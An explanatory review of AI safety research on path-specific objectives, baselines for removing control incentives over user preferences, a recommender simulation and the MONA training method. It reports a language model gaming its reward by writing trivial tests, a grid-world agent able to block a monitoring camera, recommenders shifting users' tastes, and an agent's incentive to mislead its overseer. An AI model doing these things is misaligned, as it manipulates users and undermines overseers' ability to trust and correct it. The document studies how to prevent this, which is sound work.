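| State | those that follow from a rule for how Z changes | knowledge of how Z normally develops | misses anything the rule leaves out, such as the influence of S |
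| Fixed state | the current or initial value | a record of Z, and little expected change | ignores changes that would have happened anyway |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. Suppose the person in the ice-cream example is about to leave the path without being pushed. A policy baseline with "wait" as the default includes the person's departure, so the agent waits and gets 10. With a fixed baseline, the agent plans as if the person will stay, so it goes the long way and gets 1.

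Designers should choose the default policy as carefully as the simulator. If a site has shown users sensational articles for years and its default policy is to continue, the objective treats the resulting change in their tastes as natural. The agent gains nothing by causing that change, but its score is calculated as if the change will happen, so it is rewarded for serving those tastes.

Formally, the values of Z must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the control incentive returns. They also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply.

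### Earlier designs as baselines

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to a choice of baseline, although their inventors didn't describe them that way.

- **Frozen preference model.** The designers learn a model of a person's preferences and stop updating it. This is a fixed-state baseline for preferences.
- **Current-reward-function optimization.** The agent evaluates future states with today's reward function, even if its actions would change that function. This is a fixed-state baseline for the reward function.
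- **Counterfactual reward.** The reward function is the one that would have resulted from a different policy. This is a policy baseline.
- **Decoupled approval.** The agent receives feedback on an action other than the one it took. The default policy here is the agent's own, but with a separate random draw of the action.
- **Context swapping.** A population of agents moves to new environments at every step, so that an agent doesn't benefit from changes it has made. This is close to a policy baseline, but agents return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it.

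Putting these designs in one framework also shows that they share an assumption. Each removes an incentive to control part of the state, so each is safe only if that part is stable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the earlier papers didn't acknowledge this assumption.

### The content-recommendation experiment

Their second experiment uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built to study context swapping. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose articles for users and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst. Each run lasts 2,000 steps, and the researchers used 100 random seeds.

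Preferences are the delicate state, while loyalty is part of the robust state, on the view that a site may earn loyalty by giving good service. The researchers applied the baselines to the score that determines which networks are copied:

- The fixed baseline scored every network as if users still had their initial preferences.
- The policy baseline used the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations.
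- The state baseline assumed that each user's favorite type of article became slightly more popular with that user at every step.

All three baselines reduced preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did marginally better. The paper shows the size of the drift only in a graph. Accuracy stayed comparable, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The calculations added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it later improved accuracy and produced more drift.

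Preferences drifted to some extent under every method, even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender shows a user the same topic again and again, so it causes drift even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that this environment is not stable, so removing the control incentive is not enough to make the agent safe.

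The experiment is good evidence that the method can reduce drift without giving up much in a system with known equations. It is weak evidence about real users, because nobody can observe their preferences directly or simulate them under a different policy. The results are similar for three quite different baselines, which is reassuring, but this may be only because preferences change slowly in this simulation.

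### Side effects, proxies and intentions

In the news site example, Z changes substantially even though the agent has no control incentive on it. In the first program, the path-specific agent chooses the sensational article because it brings more users back. Everyone who returns acquires the taste, so the share of users with the taste rises from 40% to 70%. An agent whose objective was to change tastes would have chosen the same article.

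Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if the agent has an incentive to control a proxy for it. Here, loyalty is a proxy for taste. They also note that a model that predicts clicks from original opinions must not have learned how earlier posts change opinions. One way to prevent this is to train it on users who each saw only one post.

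Some researchers therefore prefer definitions that include side effects. Carey defines "impact incentives", which cover an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not the influence helps it get reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also defines incentives to influence broadly, and gives the example of an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent has no instrumental reason to influence anyone, but training on this objective will still produce behavior that may influence people. The broader definitions seem better suited to a recommender, since a user whose views have become more extreme is no better off if the change was a side effect.

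Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that an agent trained on their objective can be said not to intend to use the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The graphical proof is about optimal policies, and a trained neural network's policy may not be optimal.

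Designers also have to draw the causal graph, measure enough of Z to forecast it, and decide which parts of the world are off limits. Farquhar and colleagues list all of these as open difficulties and call the last a complicated ethical decision.

### Cutting all later paths

The recommender simulation seems to be the largest published test of path-specific objectives. The closest follow-up, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses a blunter method on language models. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually happens.

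In ordinary training, an agent has a control incentive over the current state and all later states and rewards. With MONA, that incentive covers only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. The designers don't need to decide which parts of the state are delicate or simulate how Z would have behaved. But the agent can't learn from the later outcomes of its actions along any path, including paths that a path-specific objective would allow.

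One experiment compared MONA with ordinary training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to write code for. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen. Each method was run with ten random seeds. A second experiment with the same model concerned loan decisions, and a third used a small grid world in which the agent could block a camera that monitored it.

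The language-model tests had only two steps per episode, so they don't show how the method works over long tasks. With this method, the agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that removing the training incentive for multi-step plans of this kind doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them, because it may have acquired other goals.
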